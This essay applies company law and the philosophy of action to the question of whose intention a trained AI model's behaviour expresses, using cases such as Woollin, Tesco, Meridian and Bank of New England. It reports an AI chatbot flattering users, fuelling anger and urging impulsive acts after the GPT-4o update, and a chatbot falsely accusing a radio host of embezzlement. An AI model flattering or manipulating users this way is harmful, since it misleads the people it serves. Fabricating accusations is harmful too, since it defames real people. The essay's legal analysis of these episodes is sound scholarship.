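# Whose intentions a trained AI model's behaviour expresses when many teams shaped it

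## What it means for behaviour to express an intention, and who builds a model

In law, attribution means treating an act or a state of mind as belonging to a particular person or company. Attribution is difficult for AI models because many people, often in several companies, shape how a model behaves, and few of them see what the others do. When the model does something striking, it can be hard to say whether anyone meant it to. Courts have long had the same difficulty with companies, whose acts also result from the work of many people, and company law has several well-developed ways of dealing with it.

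A chatbot might flatter its users by praising weak business plans and agreeing with whatever they said last. The teams that built it may all be telling the truth when they describe their own work. The data team says it collected ordinary text from the web, and the training team says it rewarded answers that people liked. The policy team points to its written rule against flattery, and the product team says it released a model that had passed its tests.

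Something close to this happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. Together the changes weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI's written rules discouraged flattery, and some expert testers had remarked that the model "felt" slightly off, but trials with users went well and the company released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to the unintended side effects that desirable qualities,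 such as being supportive, can have.

### Intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

"We never meant it" can be true in one sense of "meant" and false in another. Lawyers distinguish several kinds of state of mind, which is their term for what a person was thinking at the time of an act. Criminal law calls it *mens rea*.

A person directly intends a result when they act in order to bring it about. *Criminal Law Directions* (Monaghan, 2022) ties direct intention to a person's aim or purpose. Suppose a product manager tells raters to prefer flattering answers because flattered customers come back. She directly intends the flattery, even though she wants it only as a means to revenue.

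A person obliquely intends a result when they act for another purpose but know that the result is virtually certain. Suppose an engineer wants to raise customer satisfaction, so he trains a model on nothing but thumbs-up ratings. He has seen every earlier run of this kind produce a model that flatters users, and he knows this one will almost certainly do the same. He obliquely intends the flattery, even though he would rather avoid it.

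The threshold of virtual certainty comes from *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), a murder case in the House of Lords. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the child died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could still find intention if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech, conceded that so high a threshold might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, since the terrorist may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. He also warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing everywhere in criminal law. The high threshold matters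 for model-building because developers are seldom virtually certain before a training run how the model will turn out. They may be after testing, so oblique intention should be easier to find at release than at the start of training.

A person can know that something will happen whether or not they want it to. Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995* has separate sections on intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Sydney Criminal Lawyers, a person knows of a result if they are aware that it exists or will exist "in the ordinary course of events". A release manager who has read test results full of flattery knows that the model flatters. If she then releases it, she comes very close to obliquely intending that it flatter the public.

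Under the Australian Criminal Code, as reproduced by the University of Nottingham, a person is reckless if they are aware of a substantial risk and take it when doing so is unjustifiable in the circumstances known to them. A launch team would be reckless if its testers warned of harmful flattery, it had no way of measuring the problem, and it released the model anyway to meet a date. OpenAI also lacked a test for flattery at launch in 2025, but the warning it had was vaguer, and whether a risk was unjustifiable is a question of fact under the Code.

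Negligence requires no awareness at all. In the American law of civil wrongs, courts ask whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected (Rane, 2024, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*). A team that never thinks to check its model for flattery, after other developers have published their troubles with it, could be negligent. Criminal law uses negligence sparingly. *Division 5 Fault elements*, a guide for practitioners from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, describes a Code that normally requires conscious attention to the elements of an offence and rarely uses negligence outside unlawful killing and injury. Negligence does little to show whose intention a behaviour expresses, because it is a failure to think of something.

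### Content match and causal path

A person can have a state of mind that fits a behaviour even if the behaviour didn't come from it. The philosopher Donald Davidson considered this problem for a single person acting alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut, and he would also like a cream soda, which he believes Gus can supply. Either wish would explain the trip, but he went for the haircut. For Davidson, this is true because the wish for a haircut caused him to go.

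It follows that a trained model's behaviour must meet two conditions to express someone's intention. The first is content match, which means that someone intended this kind of behaviour. The second is causal path, which means that the intention produced the behaviour through a choice someone made in building or releasing the model.

A model's behaviour can match what someone intended without expressing that intention. Suppose a marketing director writes a memo asking for a more flattering assistant, and nobody acts on it. The next model flatters users anyway, because their ratings happened to favour agreement. Its behaviour fits the memo but doesn't express the director's intention, because the memo had no part in producing it.

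Behaviour also does not express an intention merely because that intention led to it. An engineer adds thumbs-down ratings to catch wrong answers, and this makes the model flatter users. Davidson gives the parallel example of a man who flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. With one movement, the man intentionally lights the room and unintentionally alerts the burglar. Likewise, the engineer intentionally changed the training signals but did not intend to make the model flatter users.

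Sometimes a person wants a result and the wanting causes it, but not in the way needed to make the result intentional. Philosophers call these cases deviant causal chains. A climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. A gunman fires at his enemy and misses, but the shot frightens some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, quotes Davidson's requirement that the chain "must follow the right sort of route". The same problem can arise when a model is trained. Suppose a manager who wants a model to flatter orders a batch of flattering dialogues. The files turn out to be corrupt, so the engineers fall back on an old reward model (a model, trained on people's judgments, that scores outputs during training), which happens to score flattery highly. Her order led to the behaviour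 she wanted, but she produced it about as intentionally as the gunman killed his enemy.

One proposal for the right sort of route is that events must follow the agent's plan. Keil objects that every course of events departs a little from the plan and that plans leave out most of the detail. This objection is especially strong for model training, where nobody plans individual outputs. Other proposals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Harry Frankfurt, Christopher Peacocke and others, require guidance or feedback during the action. The climber's wish was not guiding his fingers, because they would have opened in the same way even if the rope had been stickier.

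This second idea suits model-building fairly well, because developers test, adjust and test again. If a team would have changed the training had the flattery come out too weak, the team's intention was guiding the result. A related test asks whether the model would have flattered if nobody had wanted it to. Developers can sometimes find out by repeating a cheap stage of training with one ingredient removed, but no one can run that kind of test on Larry. Keil, like Davidson, doubts that any formula will exclude every deviant chain, so deciding whether a causal path is deviant will still take some judgement.

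Direct intention satisfies content match, and so does oblique intention under *Woollin*, but recklessness and negligence do not. A reckless team may deserve blame for a model that flatters users, even though the flattery doesn't express anything the team intended.

### Who decides what

A causal path has to run through somebody's choice, and the choices fall to different people at different stages.

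Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text, much of it from the web. It gives the model most of its general knowledge, according to *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), which corrects lawyers at the workshop who took "pretraining" to mean preparing the data beforehand. The people who wrote the text make no decisions about the model. Researchers and engineers decide which sources to include and what to filter out. Their choices are recorded in source lists, filtering code and training logs, which outsiders rarely see. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 projects, found even makers of open models keeping their pretraining methods secret for competitive reasons.

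Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, on chosen examples or rewards, to make it behave in desired ways. In OpenAI's description, the developer first trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model produces responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Different people may choose the examples, select and weight the reward signals, and write the model specification, which is the developer's written statement of how its model should behave. Outside firms may supply the labellers and raters. Fine-tuning is much better documented than pretraining, with records that include specifications, instructions to raters, weightings and test results. But nobody can tell what a weighting was for from the number alone, without the discussion behind it.

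The boundary between these stages is a convention. Cooper and colleagues stress in the workshop report that both are training, and one company may fine-tune a model that another has already fine-tuned. The second company's model then has a third-party component, meaning anything in the finished system that another organisation made: a base model, training data, a teacher model whose outputs serve as training examples, or a connected tool. The buyer chooses a component whose contents the supplier has already decided. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, reports that developers of the underlying model may lack the user data that application builders hold, while the builders have limited insight into the model's design. The buyer's record of a component is mostly the supplier's documentation. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025), a study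 of such documentation on open-source platforms, found that responsibility for it was fragmented. It suggested that the original developer document where the data came from, the fine-tuner report evaluations, and the deployer keep the list of intended uses up to date.

The deployer is the company that puts the model into use, which may not be the one that trained it. Deployers write the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything), add filters, design the interface and limit access. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), they are often smaller and less technically able than developers, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs. Someone must also decide to release the model. At OpenAI in 2025, that decision followed automated tests, hands-on checks by experts, safety evaluations and a small trial with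 users, which left results and objections on file. When the model's flattery became obvious, staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, before OpenAI fully withdrew the release. Each of these steps has a date and somebody who approved it, which makes deployment the easiest stage to reconstruct from inside the company. The public knows about this launch because OpenAI later published an account, in which it conceded that it had said too little about the changes in its release notes.

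### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) argued that it is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision because many officials contribute to it in many ways. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Later, writing about oil spills and bank failures in *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejected the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," because if it excuses one person it excuses all the others, and then nobody is responsible. But he accepted that his approach has a limit, since the harm may be larger than all the individuals' fair shares of blame together.

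Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to computing in 1996. She pointed out that no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, that separate groups build separate parts, and that programs depend on other programs and on hardware. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), by Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, extended the analysis to machine learning, where a developer may build on a pretrained model that was itself built by many people.

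*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) observes that training merges the teams' contributions into one set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so one skewed guideline for raters can affect every copy in use. An investigator can open a faulty module of ordinary software and see who wrote it, but the weights aren't divided into sections by team. Cooper and colleagues still think tracing harm through the stages is a solvable technical problem. The GPT-4o episode gives this view some support, because OpenAI had a short list of suspected changes a week after the rollout, though it called this an early assessment.

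Thompson's problem is about responsibility, which people can share in proportion to what they did and can bear for results they never intended. An intention is to do something in particular, and it is much less clear how four teams' different aims combine into one. Company law has three main answers. Identification treats the state of mind of one sufficiently senior person as the company's own. Aggregation combines the partial knowledge or attitudes of several people into one state of mind; *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) likens the company on this view to a distributed information system. The organisational culture approach looks at the company's policies, systems and habits, and does not require a guilty individual. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds one version of it, the legal scholar Elise Bant's Systems Intentionality, attractive for AI developers.

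All three describe what a company intends. Often that is all a court needs, because when an employee signs a misleading letter for the company, the letter counts as the company's act. But no employee writes a chatbot's reply. At the 2023 workshop, one participant suggested solving this problem with *respondeat superior*, the doctrine that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, by treating the AI system as the employee and its user as the employer. Cooper and colleagues record another participant's reply that a court must still ask whether the employee committed a wrong, which can depend on what the employee intended. *Operational Agency* (2026) makes the same point about corporate crime, where the doctrine presupposes a culpable human being whose intent the law can pass on to the company. Unless the model has intentions of its own, which is a separate dispute, it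 has no intent for the law to pass on.

Attribution for a trained model takes two steps. The first connects people's intentions to the company, and the second connects the company's intention to what its model does. One step can succeed while the other fails. OpenAI, for example, had a written rule against flattery, but its model still flattered. A company might also make flattery its policy and then license a model that flatters because of something a supplier did years earlier. The behaviour would match the policy, but it would express the company's intention only if the company had done something to bring it about, such as choosing that model because it flattered.

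## Identification: finding one person whose intention counts

Under identification, whoever brings the case must show that one sufficiently senior person acted, or failed to act, with the required state of mind. The court then treats both the act and the state of mind as the company's own. In law, the company did the wrong itself, whereas an employer whose driver knocks down a cyclist is answering for the driver's wrong. Most of the argument in the cases has been about how senior the person must be.

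### From a shipowner to a shop manager

In 1911 the steamer *Edward Dawson* was carrying benzine from Russia to Rotterdam with leaking, salt-clogged boilers. It met a gale, and fire destroyed the ship and its cargo. A statute excused shipowners from paying for such a fire if it happened without their "actual fault or privity" (privity means, roughly, knowledge or consent). But one company owned the ship and another managed it, and neither had a mind of its own. In *Lennard's Carrying Company v Asiatic Petroleum Company* (1915), the House of Lords looked to John Lennard, the second company's managing director, who took the active part in running the ship. He knew about the boilers or had the means of knowing, and he had done nothing to keep the ship in port. Viscount Haldane called him the company's "directing mind", and the owners had to pay.

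The owners bore the burden of proof and Lennard never gave evidence, so the Lords did not need to establish what he had thought. The case that gave English law its test for a company's mind was about fault rather than intention.

The leading criminal case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). In September 1969 a poster in a Tesco store window offered washing powder at 2s. 11d. instead of 3s. 11d. The reduced packets had sold out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with ordinary ones the evening before without telling the store manager, Mr Clement. Clement wrote "All special offers O.K." in his daily record without checking the shelf. A pensioner had to pay the full price and complained to an inspector. The offence of misleading customers about a price required no state of mind, but a trader had a defence if another person was to blame and the trader had taken all reasonable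 care. Tesco blamed Clement, which could work only if the law treated him as a different person from the company.

The Lords accepted the defence. Lord Reid explained that a person who qualifies acts *as* the company rather than *for* it, and "his mind is the mind of the company". Normally only the directors, the managing director and perhaps a few other superior officers qualify. Subordinates do not, even if they have some discretion. The board can also delegate part of its management to someone, with full discretion to act without instructions, and that person then counts as the company within that area. Tesco's board had not done this. Clement managed about 60 people, but he ran one of many hundreds of stores and took orders from a branch inspector, who ranked below an area controller, a regional director and the board.

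### Whose mind a particular law is concerned with

The *Tesco* rule works badly when a law is aimed at something that directors seldom do themselves. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, faced this problem in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995). Meridian was a Hong Kong investment company. Its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager used funds under its management to help a group buy 49 per cent of a New Zealand company. New Zealand law required investors to give notice if they knew they had acquired such a large holding. Meridian gave none, and its board and managing director knew nothing about the purchase.

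Lord Hoffmann held that Koo's knowledge was Meridian's knowledge, whether or not he was generally its directing mind. In an exceptional case, a court should ask whose knowledge or state of mind counts under the particular law, given its wording and purpose. Here it was that of the person who had bought the shares with the company's authority. If the company had known only what its board knew, boards would have benefited from paying little attention to their investment managers. Lord Hoffmann read *Lennard's* in the same way. He thought Lennard counted because he did what an individual shipowner would have done, such as receiving reports about the ship and authorising repairs. By this reasoning, the person who counts under a law about the safety of training data might be the one who chooses the data, however many managers are above her.

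Court decisions under this approach are hard to predict. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) describes it as widely adopted but criticises it for giving judges and litigants too little guidance. In *Bilta v Nazir*, UK Supreme Court judges disagreed about how far attribution should vary with the context of a claim.

English criminal courts remained cautious. In *St Regis Paper Company Ltd v R* (2011), the technical manager of one of the company's mills, Mr Steer, had falsified its pollution records. The trial court let the jury treat his intention as the company's because it thought he controlled this part of its operations. The Court of Appeal held that this was wrong. Steer worked at the smallest of five mills, had two layers of management above him at that mill alone, and had no discretion under the directors' environmental policy to falsify anything. The regulations also did not depend on a looser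 rule for attributing intention, because they included offences that required none, and the company had already pleaded guilty to fourteen of those.

Of the people in these cases, Steer most resembles the head of a technical team at an AI developer. He knew exactly what was false in the records, but his intention did not count because he worked under other people's orders. Even very senior people could fail the test. In *SFO v Barclays* (2018), the Serious Fraud Office argued that three executives should be identified with the bank over its fundraising from Qatar. The courts dismissed the charges against the bank because the board had not given the executives full authority over the deals.

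### The senior manager rule

The UK now has a wider rule for crimes. Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation is guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing or organising all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to do so.

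The same definition had applied to economic crimes such as fraud and bribery since December 2023. But prosecutors had brought no cases under it by May 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), so its limits were still untested. The requirement of authority is fairly easy to meet. The government says nobody needs to have authorised the crime itself, the law firm Travers Smith reports. It is enough that the manager had authority to do that type of act, or that people in that position ordinarily do it. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* quotes the government's example of a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances.

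A head of pretraining would probably qualify at a company whose main business is making models. She decides which text the model learns from and how the largest training runs proceed, and these are a substantial part of what such a company does. Under *Tesco*, reporting to a chief technology officer would have counted heavily against her. The test in section 250 is what role she plays in managing the company's activities, and a person can play a significant role while taking orders. Slaughter and May expect courts to give more weight to practical influence than to job titles, and suggest that the definition could include senior project managers and heads of business divisions. Whether she would qualify is less clear at a conglomerate that makes models alongside dozens of other products, because pretraining may be a small part of its activities.

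A head of model behaviour is a harder case. She might lead only a dozen people, who write the model specification and the guidelines for raters. Her team is a minor part of the company by headcount or budget, but her decisions affect every conversation users have with its product. If "substantial" refers to importance as well as size, she qualifies. It shouldn't matter that a committee approves her drafts, because the Act does not require her to make the final decision. An engineer who adjusts one reward signal on her instructions would probably fall outside the definition.

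Under section 250, a company is guilty only if one of these people both qualifies as a senior manager and commits an offence, with whatever state of mind it requires. Suppose a head of pretraining orders her team to break into a rival's servers and copy its text. She has committed a computer misuse offence, and so has her company. If the finished model then outputs the rival's customer records to strangers, her intention to obtain the text does not show that anyone intended this. Section 250 also attributes only offences to companies, and much of what people worry about in models, including flattery, is not an offence.

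Many models are also trained outside the UK. Section 250 covers foreign companies, but an organisation is not liable if all the conduct took place abroad and it would not have been guilty if it had done the same thing itself. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) describes this protection as limited, because companies can still be liable for some conduct entirely abroad.

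### The American rule: any employee can count

In American federal criminal law, an offence by an employee of any rank can count as the company's under *respondeat superior* if the employee was acting within the job and meant to benefit the company. The US Supreme Court upheld this kind of liability in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), after two of the railroad's traffic managers had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers. The managers were not junior, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on their rank. A company can be liable even if it forbade the crime. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* cites a 1972 case against Hilton Hotels to show that an employee who disobeys instructions can still be acting in the course of the job.

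The British rule is now the harsher of the two in one respect. Slaughter and May point out that section 250 applies even if the manager did not mean to benefit the company, and that good compliance procedures are no defence. In principle, a company could be guilty of fraud because a manager fraudulently diverted its money.

The American rule greatly enlarges the group of people at an AI developer whose intentions can count. That group could include an engineer who sets a reward weighting or an employee who edits the system prompt without asking anyone. Prosecutors must still find one person who committed the whole offence, unless a court accepts aggregation, which is disputed.

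### The person behind a machine's output

A few courts have had to look for a human state of mind behind something a machine did. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered contracts made by computer systems. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. A fault in Quoine's platform led to trades between B2C2 and other customers at unprecedented rates, which gave B2C2 a windfall. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the other customers had made a unilateral mistake. Under that doctrine, a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about its terms and the other side knew. But nobody at B2C2 was watching when the software made the trades.

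The majority looked to the knowledge of B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that they did so because such an algorithm works within limits its programmer sets and will generally do only what he programmed it to do. The court asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept his program's offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. Asia Law Network reports that the court found B2C2 had no actual knowledge of a mistake. The court also held that the other customers had only been mistaken about how the platform would operate, which was the wrong kind of mistake for the doctrine, and Quoine lost.

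The trial court had considered only what Boonen knew when he wrote the software. The Court of Appeal extended the period to the moment of the contract, as WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains. If courts applied the same timing to AI models, they would also count what a developer learned from tests and complaints after training but before the output in question.

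*Quoine* is much less help in deciding whose knowledge matters, because its reasoning applies to deterministic algorithms, which always produce the same output from the same input. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* asks whose state of mind a court should examine when the system is not deterministic and no human takes part in making the contract. But randomness is only part of the difficulty. A developer can remove most of the randomness from a language model, so that it nearly always gives the same answer to the same question, but nobody will have decided what that answer should be. Boonen wrote the rules his program followed, whereas the engineers who train a language model choose its data and rewards and mostly don't know what rules it ends up following.

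In American defamation law, the search for a person whose state of mind counts goes back to *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper had printed an advertisement by civil rights campaigners that contained errors about events in Montgomery, Alabama, and a city commissioner, L. B. Sullivan, won $500,000 in the Alabama courts. The US Supreme Court reversed the judgment, holding that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Stories in the newspaper's own files contradicted the advertisement, but the Court held that this did not prove knowledge, because the people responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the required state of mind. They had relied on the sponsors' good reputation, which the Court considered negligent at most. They were not the newspaper's directors,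 so the Court's approach is closer to *Meridian* than to *Tesco*.

Nobody at OpenAI had an equivalent role in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court case. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist did not publish the claim. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. It also held that Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and that he had no damages to recover.

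Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it released ChatGPT knowing that it sometimes invents things. The court held that this general knowledge was not enough. The disagreement is about how narrowly to describe the behaviour. OpenAI's staff were virtually certain at release that ChatGPT would sometimes state falsehoods, so they come close to having obliquely intended that. But nobody at OpenAI had in mind that it would accuse Mark Walters of embezzlement. Defamation law concerns the particular statement, so the narrow description was the relevant one. Someone who wants to know whether a developer meant its model to be unreliable could fairly use the broad one.

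### Large firms and ignorance at the top

Identification works best on small firms. In a company of five people, the owner probably chose the training data, read the test results and released the model, so a court can examine one person's thinking about all of it. In a large company, the same person seldom has both the authority and the detailed knowledge. Hansard (1971) records that six weeks after the *Tesco* decision, a minister told Parliament that the decision had not significantly affected the protection the Act gave. An MP objected that nobody had expected a large company to escape liability by blaming one of its managers.

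Lord Reid had already answered the charge that the law favoured large firms by arguing that the small shopkeeper's counterpart was Clement, who could himself be prosecuted. That answer is reasonable if the aim is to punish whoever was careless, but it doesn't change the incentives at the top of the company. A chief executive who asks only for figures on user growth, and never for tests of flattery, won't know that the model flatters. Courts can treat someone who deliberately shuts their eyes to the obvious as knowing it, but that person must at least have suspected something. Section 250 increases the number of managers whose intentions can count, but they too can avoid asking.

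The main argument for identification is that it protects people and firms from blame for what nobody chose. Lord Justice Buxton, in a dissent that the Court of Appeal later discussed in *St Regis*, thought the rule was narrow so that companies would not be convicted of crimes of intention when they had no guilty mind. Critics of the wider rule share this concern. *Corporate Criminal Liability under the Crime and Policing Bill 2025* gives the example of a ferry company whose senior manager, drunk and tired, presses the wrong button and capsizes the ship. Under section 250 his manslaughter would become the company's, however carefully it had organised its work. The paper argues that it is fair to associate a company with a deliberate crime only if the person committed it to benefit the company. McNeill, in *Getting corporates in the dock*, likewise objects that the new test puts deterrence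 ahead of fairness.

This defence is more convincing for intention than for liability. There may be good reasons to make a developer pay for harm that nobody intended. But if no one at the company wanted or expected its model to flatter users, "the company did not intend it" may be true. Identification is much less convincing when the relevant knowledge was split among employees. One team might know that a new reward favours agreement, and another might know that the safeguard against flattery has stopped working. Anyone who knew both facts would have expected a flattering model, but identification only lets us assess the two teams' members one at a time.

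## Aggregation: adding together what different people knew and wanted

Under aggregation, a court can combine what the reward team and the safeguard team each know, and treat the company as knowing that its next model will flatter users, even if no single employee knows it. American lawyers call this collective knowledge, and its best-known case is about a bank.

### The Bank of New England

Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on each of 31 visits to the same branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he gave one teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash in a single lump. Federal law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and wilfully failing to do so was a felony if it was part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985,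 shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. At trial, McDonough and two former head tellers were acquitted, and the bank was convicted on 31 counts.

*United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) upheld a trial judge's instruction to the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. Under this instruction, if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew them all. The bank complained on appeal that this allowed a jury to convict it merely for having a poor communications network. Judge Bownes rejected the complaint, reasoning that companies divide their operations and knowledge into small components and that the company knows the aggregate. He thought the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a business organised this way.

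The instruction allowed the jury to add together different employees' knowledge (the judge's example was knowledge of a legal rule), but not their partial willingness to break the law. To find that the bank had acted wilfully, the jury had to decide either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. On indifference, the judge told them to consider the bank's efforts to teach its staff the law and check that they obeyed it, and its response to warnings.

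Prosecutors may not have needed aggregation. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". If the jury believed this, it could have attributed Murphy's own knowledge and wilfulness to the bank under the ordinary American rule, although her acquittal makes it harder to read the verdict that way. So while the case is good authority for the instruction, it doesn't clearly show a company knowing something that none of its employees knew.

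### Why knowledge is easier to add than intention

Facts known to different people can be combined to draw further conclusions. One email telling the safeguard team that the new reward favours agreement would have let somebody work out what the next model would do. American law also treats what each employee learns at work as known to the company. Once a court accepts that the company knows each fact, it can easily conclude that the company knows both.

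Intentions don't combine in this way. Suppose the product team wants people to use the assistant more often, the training team wants answers that people rate highly, and the policy team wants a supportive tone. Pursuing all three aims may well produce a model that flatters users, though no team intends that. Telling each team about the others' aims would not create an intention to flatter, and might prompt one of them to object. People form intentions together by agreeing on a plan, as the three teams would if they met and decided that the model should flatter users.

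Oblique intention is harder to classify, because it consists partly of knowledge. If a company knows everything its teams collectively know, it could obliquely intend flattery that no employee wanted or expected. This would stretch the *Woollin* test a long way. The Lords were concerned with what one man realised when he acted, and a man who realises what will happen can still stop. When the relevant facts are spread across departments, nobody decides to go ahead despite them.

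### Courts that refused to add

In March 1987 a British ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing nearly 200 people. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), by the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis, quotes a description of the ferry company as "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. In *ex parte Spooner*, judges reviewing the coroner's inquest accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, but refused to add together several people's faults to make this one guilty. A later prosecution of the company failed. Diamantis thinks this was because no single employee was sloppy enough to be grossly negligent. He considers such results unjust, but thinks the collective knowledge doctrine, which adds together what different employees knew, makes the existing American rule worse. He would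 rather let jurors infer a company's state of mind from its conduct as a whole, as they do with a person.

The fullest judicial argument against aggregation is in the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016). Mr and Mrs Kojic, experienced property developers, paid about $436,000 for a half share in land that a business associate's company was buying for $850,000. The Commonwealth Bank lent the company $480,000 and held a mortgage on the land that also secured the company's other debts to the bank.

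The Kojics' manager at the bank, Mr Coombe, knew they expected to own half the land, but did not know about the mortgage. The associate's manager, Mr Barnden, knew about the mortgage and knew the Kojics planned to buy in. The two men never discussed the deal. In 2011 the bank took the land and sold it. The trial judge added the managers' knowledge together, found that the bank had acted unconscionably (seriously against good conscience), and ordered it to pay about $637,000.

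The appeal judges unanimously reversed this decision. Chief Justice Allsop pointed out that even the managers' combined knowledge did not include the crucial fact, because neither knew that the Kojics had misunderstood the mortgage. Both could reasonably assume that the Kojics, who were experienced and were dealing with a professional conveyancer, had asked about it. The trial judge had drawn the conclusion himself from what the two managers knew.

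Justice Edelman objected to aggregation as well. He could not easily see how a company, which acts only through people, could behave unconscionably when none of those people did. He cited the English judge Devlin, who said in 1951 that two innocent minds do not add up to a dishonest one. He also thought aggregation would make companies liable almost regardless of fault. When the court asked what the bank should have done differently, the Kojics' barrister could suggest only that one officer should have handled the whole transaction. And a bank that circulated everything its staff knew might breach its duties of confidence to customers.

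Both sides in *Kojic* accepted that the two managers, Coombe and Barnden, had no duty to tell each other anything. Justice Besanko left open whether a court could add their knowledge together if they had had such a duty. AI developers usually employ testers to report what they find to the people who approve a release, so a tester's unreported result is a better candidate for aggregation than a fact that Coombe had no reason to pass on to Barnden.

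American courts have also retreated from collective knowledge. Justice Edelman cited a count by the American writer Bondi, who found that seven federal appeals circuits had rejected it since 1994. Judge Tatel gave one of the clearest rejections a year after that count, in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling radioactive material. It had promised to avoid and disclose conflicts of interest, but it also worked for firms involved in a recycling project. A jury found that it had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment, and the judgment came to about $6.5 million.

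The appeals court ordered a new trial on those claims because the trial judge had let the jury rely on the "collective knowledge" of the company's employees. The False Claims Act requires actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, and the court did not want it to make contractors liable for accidental or negligent breaches. In a passage quoted in the law firm Crowell's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010), the court objected to proving guilty knowledge by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge". The ruling depends on the wording of one civil statute, so it does not settle the matter for criminal law. But when a statute already covers deliberate ignorance, there is little need to aggregate what employees knew.

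### What some laws do allow

Unlike *Spooner*, section 12.4 of Australia's Criminal Code allows a court to find a company negligent by looking at its conduct as a whole and adding together what any number of its employees did, even if none of them was individually negligent. Poor supervision or a failure to get information to the people who need it can be evidence of the company's negligence.

The section adds up conduct rather than thoughts. This is possible because negligence means falling below a standard of care, and many small lapses can together leave a company far below it. Suppose a developer's data team skips one check, its training team reuses an old test, and its launch team shortens a trial by a week. Each lapse might be excusable, while the company's care as a whole is plainly inadequate. That would be a reason to punish the company, but not evidence of any intention.

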